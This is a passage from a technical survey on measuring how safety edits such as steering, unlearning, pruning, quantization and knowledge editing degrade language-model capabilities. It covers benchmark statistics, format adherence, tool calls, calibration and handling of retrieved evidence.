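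Herbster and colleagues found that the multiple-choice questions in MMLU were more sensitive to steering than MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, which grade written answers. Multiple choice is therefore not always the weaker test. But when they steered against toxicity, they used only AlpacaEval. SwFC's win rate against the unsteered model, which would be 50% if nothing were lost, fell to 6% at a steering strength of 3. An evaluator who dropped either kind of test could miss serious damage.

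Letter scoring also can't detect the effects of a method that steers only the tokens the model generates. The probabilities of A to D come from processing the prompt alone, so the steering can't change them, and the MMLU score will be the same as the unsteered model's at any steering strength.

### How small a loss a benchmark can detect

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of questions. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on N questions is

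SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

At 65% accuracy, the standard error of an MMLU score is 0.4 points on all 14,042 questions and 2.4 points on a subset of 400. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large, so a score from the subset could be off by four points.

When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. Many people instead combine the models' standard errors as if the scores came from separate samples. Kübler and colleagues point out that this overstates the uncertainty, because the models agreed on most of the questions.

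Suppose an edited model answers 1,000 questions, and 60 answers go from right to wrong while 40 go from wrong to right:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 590 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 40 | 310 |

Accuracy has fallen from 65% to 63%. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the drop looks like noise. Under the paired test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, a loss this large is as likely to occur by chance as at least 60 heads in 100 fair coin tosses. That probability is 2.8%, which is reasonable evidence of a real loss. The paired standard error is about 1 point, so the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 4 points.

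The p-value depends only on the 60 answers lost and the 40 gained. If those were the only changes on all of MMLU, the p-value would still be 2.8%, but the loss would be only 0.14 points. A developer therefore needs to report the size of the loss and its margin of error along with the p-value. A non-significant result doesn't show that an edit left performance intact. With 55 answers lost and 45 gained, the p-value is 18%, but a loss of nearly 3 points is still plausible.

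Testing the original and edited models on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, measuring the change in accuracy to within one point takes about 3,800 questions. With separate samples at 65% accuracy, it would take about 17,500, more than MMLU contains.

Kübler and colleagues tried their version of the test on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, or 20,282 for the 70B model. Some of the results were:

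| Model and change | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers flipped | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, different type of GPU | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and activations | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Llama 8B base model, pruned and distilled | −2.59 | 21.0% | below 0.0001 |

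Running the same model again changed 1.3% of the outcomes. The two 8-bit versions of Llama 8B had almost the same number of flips, but only one lost accuracy. A rule that ignores accuracy losses below 2 points would have missed that version's loss and the 0.29-point loss in the 70B model.

Large drops can have causes other than the edit. A 4-bit Llama 70B scored 17.7% in this study, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the 4-bit model in a different program, and they suspect a bug in the software they first used.

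Testing several benchmarks separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With six benchmarks, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless edit has about a 26% chance of triggering at least one. Pooling all the questions into one test avoids this but can hide a narrow loss. For one 8-bit version of Llama 8B, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, while a test based on the worst single benchmark, corrected for that selection, gave 0.014. Both tests are worth running because a safety edit may damage only one subject.

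Evaluators can also save work by dropping questions whose outcome rarely changes. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama 8B ten times, with some randomness, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the set almost in half but kept 86–89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. The shortcut is riskier for unlearning than for compression, because a safety edit might damage the knowledge needed for questions the original model always got right.

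### From short questions to long tasks

Users increasingly give models jobs with many steps, such as searching a database and then acting on the results. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) built ACBench to test how well compressed models handle such work. They tested 15 models, with quantization and pruning as the compression methods, on tool use, workflow planning, long documents, and interactive tasks such as text adventures and simulated science experiments.

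With 4-bit quantization, models lost 1–3% on short exercises in workflow planning and tool use but 10–15% on the interactive tasks that ACBench calls real-world applications. A model can write a plan in one response, but to carry it out, it must react to results, and an early mistake can spoil every later step.

The best compression method also changed with the task. For tool use, Dong and colleagues recommend GPTQ, a quantization method, at 4 bits. On the interactive tasks, only AWQ, another quantization method, and Wanda, a pruning method, kept acceptable performance. On a test of very long outputs, Wanda and SparseGPT did about as well as AWQ when applied to Qwen2.5-7B, but with InternLM2.5-7B only AWQ matched the uncompressed model. A developer who chose a method by tool-use scores alone might have picked one that failed at the interactive tasks.

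Model size also mattered. On two sets of planning tasks that need detailed language understanding, performance fell by up to 50% for quantized versions of Qwen2.5-3B but held steady for the 32B model. On operating-system and shopping tasks, which allow fewer actions, performance stayed around 80% under every compression method.

Two models can have similar MMLU scores but differ greatly in written reasoning. In the long-output test, compressed versions of Qwen2.5-3B had MMLU scores similar to those of 7B models but scored about 11% on GSM8K, compared with 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because the models differ in size, this comparison doesn't show that compression caused the gap.

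Further training can similarly improve a model's reasoning scores while weakening its tool use and planning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on the answers of a larger reasoning model, and it improved on traditional reasoning tests. But it scored 43.6% on tool use, compared with 70% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and made 1% progress in a planning game, compared with 33%. Some of this gap may predate the distillation, because DeepSeek started from a mathematics version of Qwen. Unlearning may cause the same kind of loss, because it is also further training and its retain sets rarely include tool calls.

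The results on interactive tasks are less precise than those on short tasks. ACBench has between 20 and 90 tasks in each interactive environment. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for 40 tasks and about 3 for all 270. A loss of 10–15% across several models is probably real, but a ranking of two methods within one environment may be due to chance.

Steering can also do damage that builds up over a conversation, which a test with one question and one answer would miss. Herbster and colleagues ran 40 conversations of ten turns each with a simulated user in distress. All three methods kept the model compassionate, but with SwFC the text became less coherent as the conversation went on, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%. With StMP, repetition stayed level.

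Results on long tasks can be hard to interpret because an edit may affect them in more than one way. Herbster and colleagues had models play *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. When they steered the impostors towards honesty, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. They attribute this to honesty and argue that neither method measurably harms capability. But StTP for honesty had lowered the same Llama model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors steered with StTP may have lost partly because they played worse. StMP lowered the score by only about 3 points, so its result is better evidence that honesty raised the crew's win rate.

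## Following instructions and output formats

In many long tasks, a program reads the model's replies and can act on them only if they have the expected format. Format adherence covers following instructions that code can check, such as a word limit or a required section. It also covers writing valid tool calls or JSON (a strict text format for passing data between programs) and putting the final answer where the program will read it. An edit can damage either format adherence or the model's knowledge while leaving the other intact.

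### How IFEval checks a reply

The usual test of checkable instructions is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of instruction, such as avoiding commas, writing only in lower case or ending with a specified phrase. In one prompt, the model must use fewer than 487 words to say who built the first artificial ice rink.

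Each type of instruction has its own code that checks the reply and returns true or false. The code for a word limit counts the words, and the code for JSON tests whether the whole reply is valid JSON. This is the strict check, and it fails some replies over trivial formatting, such as asterisks that bold the required closing phrase.

The loose check runs the same code on altered copies of the reply. The alterations are removing asterisks, removing the first line and removing the last line, applied in every combination. Including the original reply, this gives eight versions, and the instruction counts as followed if any of them passes. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON after the line "Sure, here is the answer:", which fails the strict check but passes the loose one. The loose check can also miss real violations.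 For example, a 60-word reply passes a 50-word limit if 15 of its words are in the first line.

Instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions the model followed, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction. Suppose a model receives 100 prompts with two instructions each and breaks 40 of the 200 instructions. Its instruction-level accuracy is 80%. If it breaks both instructions on 20 prompts, its prompt-level accuracy is also 80%, but if it breaks one instruction on each of 40 prompts, its prompt-level accuracy is 60%.

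The four scores are most useful together. If an edit lowers strict accuracy but not loose accuracy, the model has probably started adding extra words or formatting around its replies. This can cause problems for a program that reads the replies, but it hardly matters to a human reader. If both fall, the model is breaking the instructions themselves.

None of the four depends on the quality of the reply. For example, both a refusal and "Car. Car. Car." would satisfy an instruction to use fewer than 487 words. The report on the Arabic-centred models *Jais 2* (2026) describes a stricter rule that gives a reply zero if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language. A fluent refusal would still pass, so evaluators also need to rate whether the reply addresses the request, which a later section covers.

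### A right answer in the wrong place

Suppose a prompt asks how many pencils there are in 14 boxes of 12, and tells the model to finish with "Answer:" and the number. Strict extraction accepts only a number after that label. Flexible extraction takes the last number in the reply, with or without the label.

| End of the reply | Strict | Flexible | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: 168" | right | right | nothing |
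| "So there are 168 pencils." | wrong | right | the format |
| "So there are 168 pencils in the 14 boxes." | wrong | wrong | the format, then the extraction |
| "Answer: 158" | wrong | wrong | the arithmetic |

In the second row, the strict result means that the edit has broken the model for any software that reads the labelled line, while the flexible result means that the model can still do the arithmetic. An evaluator who reports only the strict result as "mathematics accuracy" will wrongly attribute a loss of arithmetic ability to the edit, when the model lost the required output format. The third row is a reason to read some of the failures, because flexible extraction makes mistakes too.

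This problem affects *Mind the Performance Gap*, a steering study by Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026). They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's internal features. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions under 14 such requests. The models reasoned in writing, then marked their choice with an answer tag. A judge model rated coherence from 1 to 5.

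| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Coherence, unsteered | Coherence, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 64.1% | 46.3% | 4.57 | 2.24 |
| Llama 70B | 85.5% | 73.4% | 4.95 | 3.89 |

The losses are 17.8 and 12.1 points. (The paper's abstract gives larger ones because it compares steering with prompting, which scored slightly above the unsteered models.)

The researchers counted a reply without a valid tag as a wrong answer. They found that missing tags strongly correlated with incoherent text, so many of those replies were probably useless anyway. But the worst results are hard to interpret because the accuracy figures don't separate missing tags from wrong choices. Steering the 8B model to be educational cut its accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give. A model that reached the right answer half the time and left out the tag half the time would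 score about the same. The share of untagged replies and a second score from flexible extraction would show how much knowledge the model retained. The researchers also ran Auto Steer only at its default strength, so a gentler setting might have done less harm.

### One letter for every question

The opposite error is to give a model credit for correctly formatted answers when it can't do the task. A model that picks A on every four-option multiple-choice question always gives a valid answer and gets about a quarter of the questions right.

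Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, seem to have met a case of this. They steered models to trust a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had memorised. Their method, KPI, changes around ten internal features, while an earlier method, SPARE, changes many more. When they steered only the last token of the prompt, MMLU scores stayed within a point of the originals with both methods. They then steered every token, using features chosen from two different datasets:

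| Model | Unsteered | SPARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.1% | 24.2% | 63.3–63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 26.3–30.1% | 62.5–63.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.6% | 22.95% | 60.1–67.1% |

With SPARE, the models produced fragments of web addresses such as "www.://". Gemma scored 22.95% with both sets of features. Such a match would be unlikely if the model were guessing afresh on each question, but it would occur if the model always gave the same letter, because its score would then equal that letter's share of the answer key. This is an inference, since the researchers don't report which letters the model chose. A quick count of its A, B, C and D answers would confirm it.

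A score near chance doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, either. Suppose the original model scores the options A to D at 3, 5, 2 and 1, where B is right, and steering adds 4 to A on every question. A now has the highest score, 7, but B still scores higher than C and D. If the evaluator subtracts each letter's average score over the whole test, the preference for B may reappear. That would matter to someone trying to repair the edit, but not to a user who gets pieces of a web address.

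On GSM8K, the same researchers steered only the last prompt token and used flexible extraction. With SPARE, Gemma's score fell from 62.6% to between 53.0% and 55.4%, though its MMLU score had barely changed. Flexible extraction accepts answers without the required label, so much of that loss probably comes from arithmetic errors. Without a strict score as well, we can't tell how many of the answers still marked correct had moved from the required position.

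### Unlearning: little evidence so far

In the comparison described earlier, Fan and colleagues found that one unlearning method, DPO, kept IFEval scores close to the original model's. *RapidUn* (2025) reports that unlearning can lower IFEval scores, particularly prompt-level strict accuracy. That is the strictest of the four scores, so small lapses would show up there first.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports all four scores for a Llama-3.2-3B model unlearned with the SimNPO method, with and without an added training term. The term raised prompt-level strict accuracy from 48.2% to 48.6% and lowered prompt-level loose accuracy from 57.5% to 55.5%. Reporting only one of these scores could suggest a gain or a loss, depending on which was chosen, but both differences are well within sampling error. Both models had been through unlearning, so comparing them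 doesn't show how much accuracy either lost from it.

Tool use after unlearning is even harder to interpret. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave unlearned models a search tool and scored their answers by word overlap with a reference answer. A model that fails at the tool call and returns nothing scores zero, which on the forget set looks the same as successful unlearning. The researchers tested the original models only without tools, so their results can't separate damage caused by unlearning from trouble the models already had with tools.

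### Pruning breaks tool calls first

The evidence on pruning is much clearer. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small chat models. They tested JSON against a required structure, and tested function calls with items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where the function's name and arguments both have to match. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept before any retraining:

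| Model | IFEval | Valid JSON | Function calls | MMLU | MMLU, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43% | 6% | 0% | 76% | −5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 4% | 0% | 57% | 24% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 33% | 21% | 5% | 87% | 68% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 66% | 49% | 4% | 72% | 9% |

IFEval is a poor stand-in for tool use here, since OLMo kept two-thirds of its IFEval score but almost none of its function calling. Most of the Llama and Qwen failures were structural. Llama wrote a parseable call on only 6% of the function-calling prompts, and Qwen on none. When a call can't be parsed, the test can't measure whether the model would have picked the right function.

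Function calling recovered faster than mathematics during a short retraining. After one million tokens of mixed data, function calling returned to 88–97% of its original score in three models and 54% in Qwen, while GSM8K reached only 15–38%. The training data resembled the tests, so recovery on other tools might be slower. Llama's JSON score reached 149% of the original, which means the model learned a format during retraining that it had handled badly before pruning.

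A model can stop producing the right output format while keeping most of the underlying ability. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model whose function calling fell almost to zero after heavy training on mathematical proofs. Only 100 examples of tool use restored most of it, even though they used a different call format from the test and came from another subject. So few examples could hardly have taught the skill from nothing. However, the restored model had a new tendency to call a tool whenever one was available, even when it should not have.

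### Can pruning improve instruction following?

Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, reported that it can. Martra removed units from inside the layers of Llama-3.2 models, without retraining, and IFEval scores rose by 46% in the 1B model and 39% in the 3B model. Those are relative gains in base models. The 1B results also include a chat version:

| 1B model and share of units removed | IFEval | MMLU | WikiText perplexity |
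|---|---|---|---|
| Base, none | 10.4% | 31.1% | 11.6 |
| Base, 40% | 15.2% | 26.9% | 56.3 |
| Base, 60% | 13.7% | 25.5% | 323 |
| Chat, none | 36.4% | 45.6% | – |
| Chat, 40% | 14.6% | 26.1% | – |
| Chat, 60% | 13.7% | 24.6% | – |

The 46% gain amounts to about 26 more prompts out of 541. The chat model, the usual starting point for a safety edit, lost more than half its score.

Martra's explanation is that pruning removes what instruction tuning added and leaves a more basic ability in place. But the 13.7% that both versions end at may simply be what damaged text scores by chance, since nonsense can also avoid commas or stay under a word limit. A model with a perplexity of 323 on Wikipedia is unlikely to be following many instructions. An evaluator could measure this chance score by checking each prompt's instructions against a reply to a different prompt.

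### From a malformed call to a failed task

A small increase in invalid calls matters more when a task needs many calls. Suppose an edit lowers the share of valid calls from 99.5% to 98%, errors are independent, and one invalid call ends the task. The chance of completing 20 calls falls from 90% to 67%. A test with 150 prompts, the number Dhoka and colleagues used for JSON, would on average show about one failure before the edit and three after it, which is too few to tell the two models apart. If the software can retry after an error, and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, the edited model's chance of finishing rises to about 99%. But with greedy decoding and an unchanged prompt, the second attempt will usually repeat the mistake.

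*SKIM* (2026), a study of pruning models that use tools, notes that production systems mostly enforce the output structure to avoid malformed calls. At each step the software rules out every token that would break the grammar, so even a badly damaged model writes valid JSON if it finishes before reaching the token limit. Validity measured with enforcement on therefore can't detect damage. An evaluator should measure validity with enforcement off, then turn enforcement on and check whether the contents are right.

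The format of tool calls also affects scores. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared calls written as JSON with calls written as program code, using 14 models and the BFCL tests. Two GPT-5.6 models scored 10.6 points higher with code, but on tasks that need several calls at once, code scored 14.1 points lower on average. The individual results are imprecise because some of the test sets are small. Still, a developer comparing an edited model with its original needs to test both in the format that the product uses.

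A call can pass every syntax check and still do the wrong thing, such as dimming the wrong lamp. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned and retrained four models that control household devices, then tested them on more than 19,500 requests. In the conventional, densely connected models, pruning by 50% lowered accuracy by 21.1 points on the operation, 24.2 on the device, 14.5 on the name of the setting and 20.7 on its value. The researchers suggest that operations and setting names come from a small, repeated list, while the device and the value depend on the particular home and request.

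One of these models, Qwen3-4B, also refused more of the requests it could have carried out. It refused 7.7% of them before pruning and either 56.2% or 80.8% at 50% pruning, depending on the method. The version with the higher rate correctly took no action on 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would have scored nearly perfectly on a test made up only of those. A low rate of valid JSON or tool calls is a strong warning that an automated task will fail, but a high rate is weak evidence that it will succeed. To confirm success, the evaluator has to run the calls and check that the right lamp changed.

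## Calibration, abstention and judging evidence

Any model will sometimes be wrong, so the software around it needs a way to decide which answers to hold back. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, describe a help desk that sends out a model's answer only if the answer's probability is above a threshold, and passes the rest of the questions to a human operator. Customers get more wrong answers if an edit makes the model overconfident, and operators spend their time on questions the model had got right if the edit makes it underconfident, though the model's accuracy could be the same in both cases.

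### Expected calibration error

The usual score for calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The confidence can be the probability the model gives its answer or a figure it states when asked, such as "80% sure". Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidence always falls in one of three bins:

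| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.13. It doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and this model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two. Hasegawa and colleagues therefore add a signed score that leaves out the absolute value. The signed score equals average confidence minus accuracy, regardless of how the bins are chosen. Here it is 81% minus 70%, or +0.11.

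Small test sets inflate expected calibration error (ECE). With only 20 answers in the first bin, chance alone typically shifts the share of correct answers by about 11 percentage points. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance shifts in either direction count as error. One remedy is to choose bins that each hold the same number of answers.

A larger problem is that a model can get a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But because every answer has the same confidence, the help desk can only send all of them, including the 40% that are wrong, or none.

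### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident and lets the model answer more and more of them. Coverage is the share it answers, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. In this example, both models get three of five questions right:

| Coverage | Original: next answer | Original: risk | Edited: next answer | Edited: risk |
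|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | right | 0% | wrong | 100% |
| 40% | right | 0% | right | 50% |
| 60% | wrong | 33% | right | 33% |
| 80% | right | 25% | wrong | 50% |
| 100% | wrong | 40% | right | 40% |

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the risks, and lower is better. It is about 0.20 for the original model and 0.55 for the edited one. If the help desk sends out only the two most confident answers, the original makes no mistakes and the edited model gets one of the two wrong. The model that always reports 60% confidence would average 0.40, because its ranking is random.

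AURC and ECE detect different kinds of damage. If an edit halved every confidence score, ECE would change, but AURC wouldn't, because the ranking would be the same. A developer can repair this damage by rescaling the scores or moving the threshold, but no threshold will restore a ranking that an edit has scrambled.

AURC also rises when a model makes more mistakes. With three right answers out of five, the best possible ranking gives an AURC of 0.13, and with two it gives 0.29. An evaluator therefore has to read a change in AURC alongside the change in accuracy.

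### Underconfidence about edited facts

Hasegawa and colleagues used ROME, MEND and IKE to edit facts in ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, five base models and five chat versions. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and doesn't change the weights. One edit was meant to make the models say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. The researchers then asked about each edited fact in the wording used for the edit and in a paraphrase.

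On paraphrased prompts from one of the two datasets, ROME moved the signed score towards underconfidence in all ten models, though in one Mistral model the shift was too small to distinguish from noise. After editing, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B was right 67% of the time, but its average confidence was about 52%. A help desk that sent answers with less than 60% confidence to an operator would probably send many of the model's correct answers too.

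Expected calibration error (ECE) got worse in six of the ten models and better in four. Three of those four were chat models that had been overconfident before the edit, so a shift towards underconfidence reduced their error. The researchers think the shift occurs because an edit counts as finished once the new answer is clearly more probable than the alternatives, and nothing raises its probability further to match the accuracy.

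However, the comparison is uneven because the researchers scored the original models on the true answers and the edited models on the new ones. No original model got more than 25% of the paraphrased prompts right, while accuracy after editing with ROME was between 38% and 69%. The signed score falls whenever accuracy rises more than confidence, so some of the shift comes from the change of task. Both Qwen models scored 0% before editing, which suggests a formatting problem. With no right answers, they couldn't have been underconfident at that point.

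The 15-point gap in the edited Llama is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the original model's score, but the scoring may have widened it. The researchers multiplied the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so an answer of three tokens at 0.85 each gets a confidence of only 0.61. Any probability the model gives to another wording of the same answer also lowers the measured confidence.

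Edits may make a model overconfident on questions with several reasonable answers. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) argue in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* that training a model towards one answer suppresses the other plausible ones. For example, if doctors split 60–40 between two diagnoses, an edit that installs the first as the only answer makes the model overconfident. Their editing method trains the model towards the 60–40 split instead.

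### Calibration after pruning, steering and unlearning

Pruning can damage calibration before it does much harm to accuracy. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, which carry information between tokens, from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on eight question datasets. With up to eight layers removed, accuracy usually fell by less than 6 points. They report that pruning worsened expected calibration error (ECE) in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, and that in 30 of them changes in calibration didn't track changes in accuracy.

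In some of their results, ECE improved even though the model got worse. On tests that ask whether a text is positive or negative, the pruned Qwen models tended to have lower ECE and lower accuracy. The researchers suggest that confidence fell along with accuracy, which narrowed the gap between them. Some of the 40 combinations provide little information about the effect of pruning. On one of these tests, which has two options, Llama-2 was already near chance before pruning, so the test could not show a loss of ability. It scored 49.4% before pruning and 49.1% at every level of pruning listed.

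Recalibrating a pruned model doesn't restore the information it lost. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) considers systems that return a list of candidate answers, long enough to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. Recalibrating on fresh questions restores the 90%, but if pruning has made the plausible answers harder to tell apart, the lists have to get longer. On a four-option exam, the average list might grow from 1.5 options to 3, making it less useful even though it includes the right answer just as often.

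Steering can strongly change a model's confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separates high from low confidence, on 500 questions where the model could choose to abstain. The model abstained on 66.5% of them at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. A safety vector that partly overlaps with such a direction could accidentally have a similar effect. If a steered model gives fewer wrong answers, an evaluator should compare it with the unsteered model at the same coverage to check whether it is just answering fewer questions.

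Steering can also improve ECE without improving any answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate how likely the model was to answer correctly. It then steered the model's stated confidence towards that estimate, which cut ECE by a factor of four to seven. This helps users because the probe's estimates differ from question to question. But steering the model to state its average accuracy every time would also bring ECE close to zero, and users would no longer know which answers to trust.

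*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suppressed a direction linked to overconfidence in six combinations of model and dataset. In most of them, calibration improved up to a moderate edit strength, then levelled off or got worse. All three studies steered confidence on purpose, so they don't show how much a vector meant to cause refusals would change it.

There is only indirect evidence about how unlearning affects calibration. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, used unlearning to make models less certain about easy science questions. Gradient ascent reduced certainty more than methods that keep the model close to the original, and it also reduced certainty on similar questions outside the forget set. They used the uncertain model to train a probe, which they then applied to the original model. They measured the probe's calibration, so their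 results don't show whether the unlearned model's own confidence still matched its accuracy.

### A thousand edits, tested on other facts

Many products search for documents and put them in the model's prompt. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the document may be a genuine update or an error. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether editing some facts changes how a model handles such conflicts over other facts.

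The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the edits were 1,000 false facts from CounterFact. The 500 test facts had no subject in common with the edits. Anand kept the 174 that the original model got right with confidence under three different prompt templates, and prepared four passages about each:

- one that agrees with the model's memory
- one that presents a different answer as a genuine update
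- one that states the different answer as a plain, false claim
- one that backs the false claim with an authority it doesn't have

The last three passages all give the same answer, so the model has only their wording to go on. For each passage, Anand computed

M = log P(different answer) − log P(remembered answer)

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, M is log 6, or about 1.79, and the model favours the different answer. Swapping them makes M about −1.79, which means the model favours the answer from its memory. The absolute value of M serves as the model's confidence in its decision, and ranking decisions by it gives a risk-coverage curve.

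The methods included MEMIT, AlphaEdit (which restricts weight changes to directions meant to spare unrelated knowledge) and LoRA (fine-tuning that trains small added matrices). Anand ran LoRA at an aggressive and a gentle setting, and chose the gentle one by edit success and locality alone. For comparison, other versions of the model received random changes to their weights:

| Version of Qwen | MMLU | Perplexity | ECE | Rise in AURC |
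|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0.296 | – |
| Random noise, matched in size to an edit | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.313 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.299 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.311 | 0.102 |
| Random noise, strongest setting | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.483 | 0.088 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.7 | 0.273 | 0.164 |

After gentle LoRA, the model's MMLU score was unchanged, but AURC rose about twenty times as much as with matched noise. In the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. This increase is roughly three times the increase in the overall error rate, so the drop in overall accuracy understates the harm to a system that acts only on confident decisions.

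ECE hardly changed in this version. Anand reports ECE with the general capability scores, not for the document decisions, so it doesn't test those decisions directly. Still, a developer who relied on it would have seen no warning. The AlphaEdit version had a lower ECE than the original, although its MMLU score was close to chance.

Gentle LoRA made the model trust documents less, with a median shift in M of −8.47, while MEMIT made it trust them more, with a median shift of +1.69, so the damage wasn't a general shift in either direction. Both methods also reduced the standard deviation of M for false claims, by 36% with gentle LoRA and 38% with MEMIT. Shrinking every M by the same factor would leave the ranking and AURC unchanged, so the edits must also have changed which decisions the model was most confident about.

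### How well the controls hold up

Repeating the evaluation without any edit reproduced the original results, so the measurement wasn't causing the change. Anand also tried random noise at five strengths to see whether general damage could explain the loss. The strongest noise severely lowered the model's MMLU score but raised AURC by less than MEMIT did.

The cleanest comparison is between MEMIT and another noisy version, which had a lower MMLU score (56.5%) and slightly higher perplexity. In the noisy version, the median of M shifted almost as much as with MEMIT, but the standard deviation of M fell far less. The two standard deviations differed by 37% of the original standard deviation, with a 95% interval of 28% to 45%.

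Gentle LoRA is a weaker case than its identical MMLU score suggests, because its perplexity tripled. The strongest noise produced a similar perplexity and raised AURC by 82% as much as gentle LoRA did. Anand replies that this noise also ruined the MMLU score, so no single measure of damage explains the gap. That is fair, but gentle LoRA clearly did some general damage that didn't show up in its MMLU score.

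The equal MMLU scores also don't rule out a small loss of accuracy. Every MMLU score that Anand lists is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, as a sample of 400 questions would produce. With that sample, the original model and the gentle LoRA version would each have answered 251 correctly. If 20 answers had changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points. The gentle LoRA result on Qwen also comes from a single ordering of the edits.

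Another control trained each edit towards the answer for a different fact. After 100 edits with aggressive LoRA, this shuffled training narrowed the spread of M as much as the real edits did, so Anand attributes that version's damage to fine-tuning in general and leaves the version out of the main argument. At 1,000 edits, the shuffled training ruined the model and couldn't serve as a control, so the experiment can't show whether the new facts or the heavy training did the damage, though either cause leaves the same problem for a developer deciding whether to ship the edited model.

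The effect also appeared with paraphrased questions, a second set of facts and a second model, Mistral-7B. Its size on Mistral is very uncertain, because gentle LoRA raised AURC by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149 in three runs that differed only in the order of the same 1,000 edits. All three increases are more than ten times the largest increase from matched noise, which is strong evidence that gentle LoRA raises AURC on Mistral.

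Anand also looked for the source of MEMIT's damage by applying parts of the edit separately. MEMIT changes weight matrices in five layers. Applying the change in any one layer had almost no effect on the spread of M, so a developer who tested the layers one at a time would have missed the damage. Leaving the change out of any one layer undid only about half the loss of spread.

### Answers based on retrieved documents

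Comparing the probabilities of two answers may not predict what a model writes, so Anand also had the models answer questions freely using retrieved documents. The collection held a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each fact, along with 600 irrelevant ones. Every model received the same three documents for a given question, so differences in retrieval can't explain the results:

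| Version of Qwen | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 59.2% |
| Gentle LoRA | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 2.9% |

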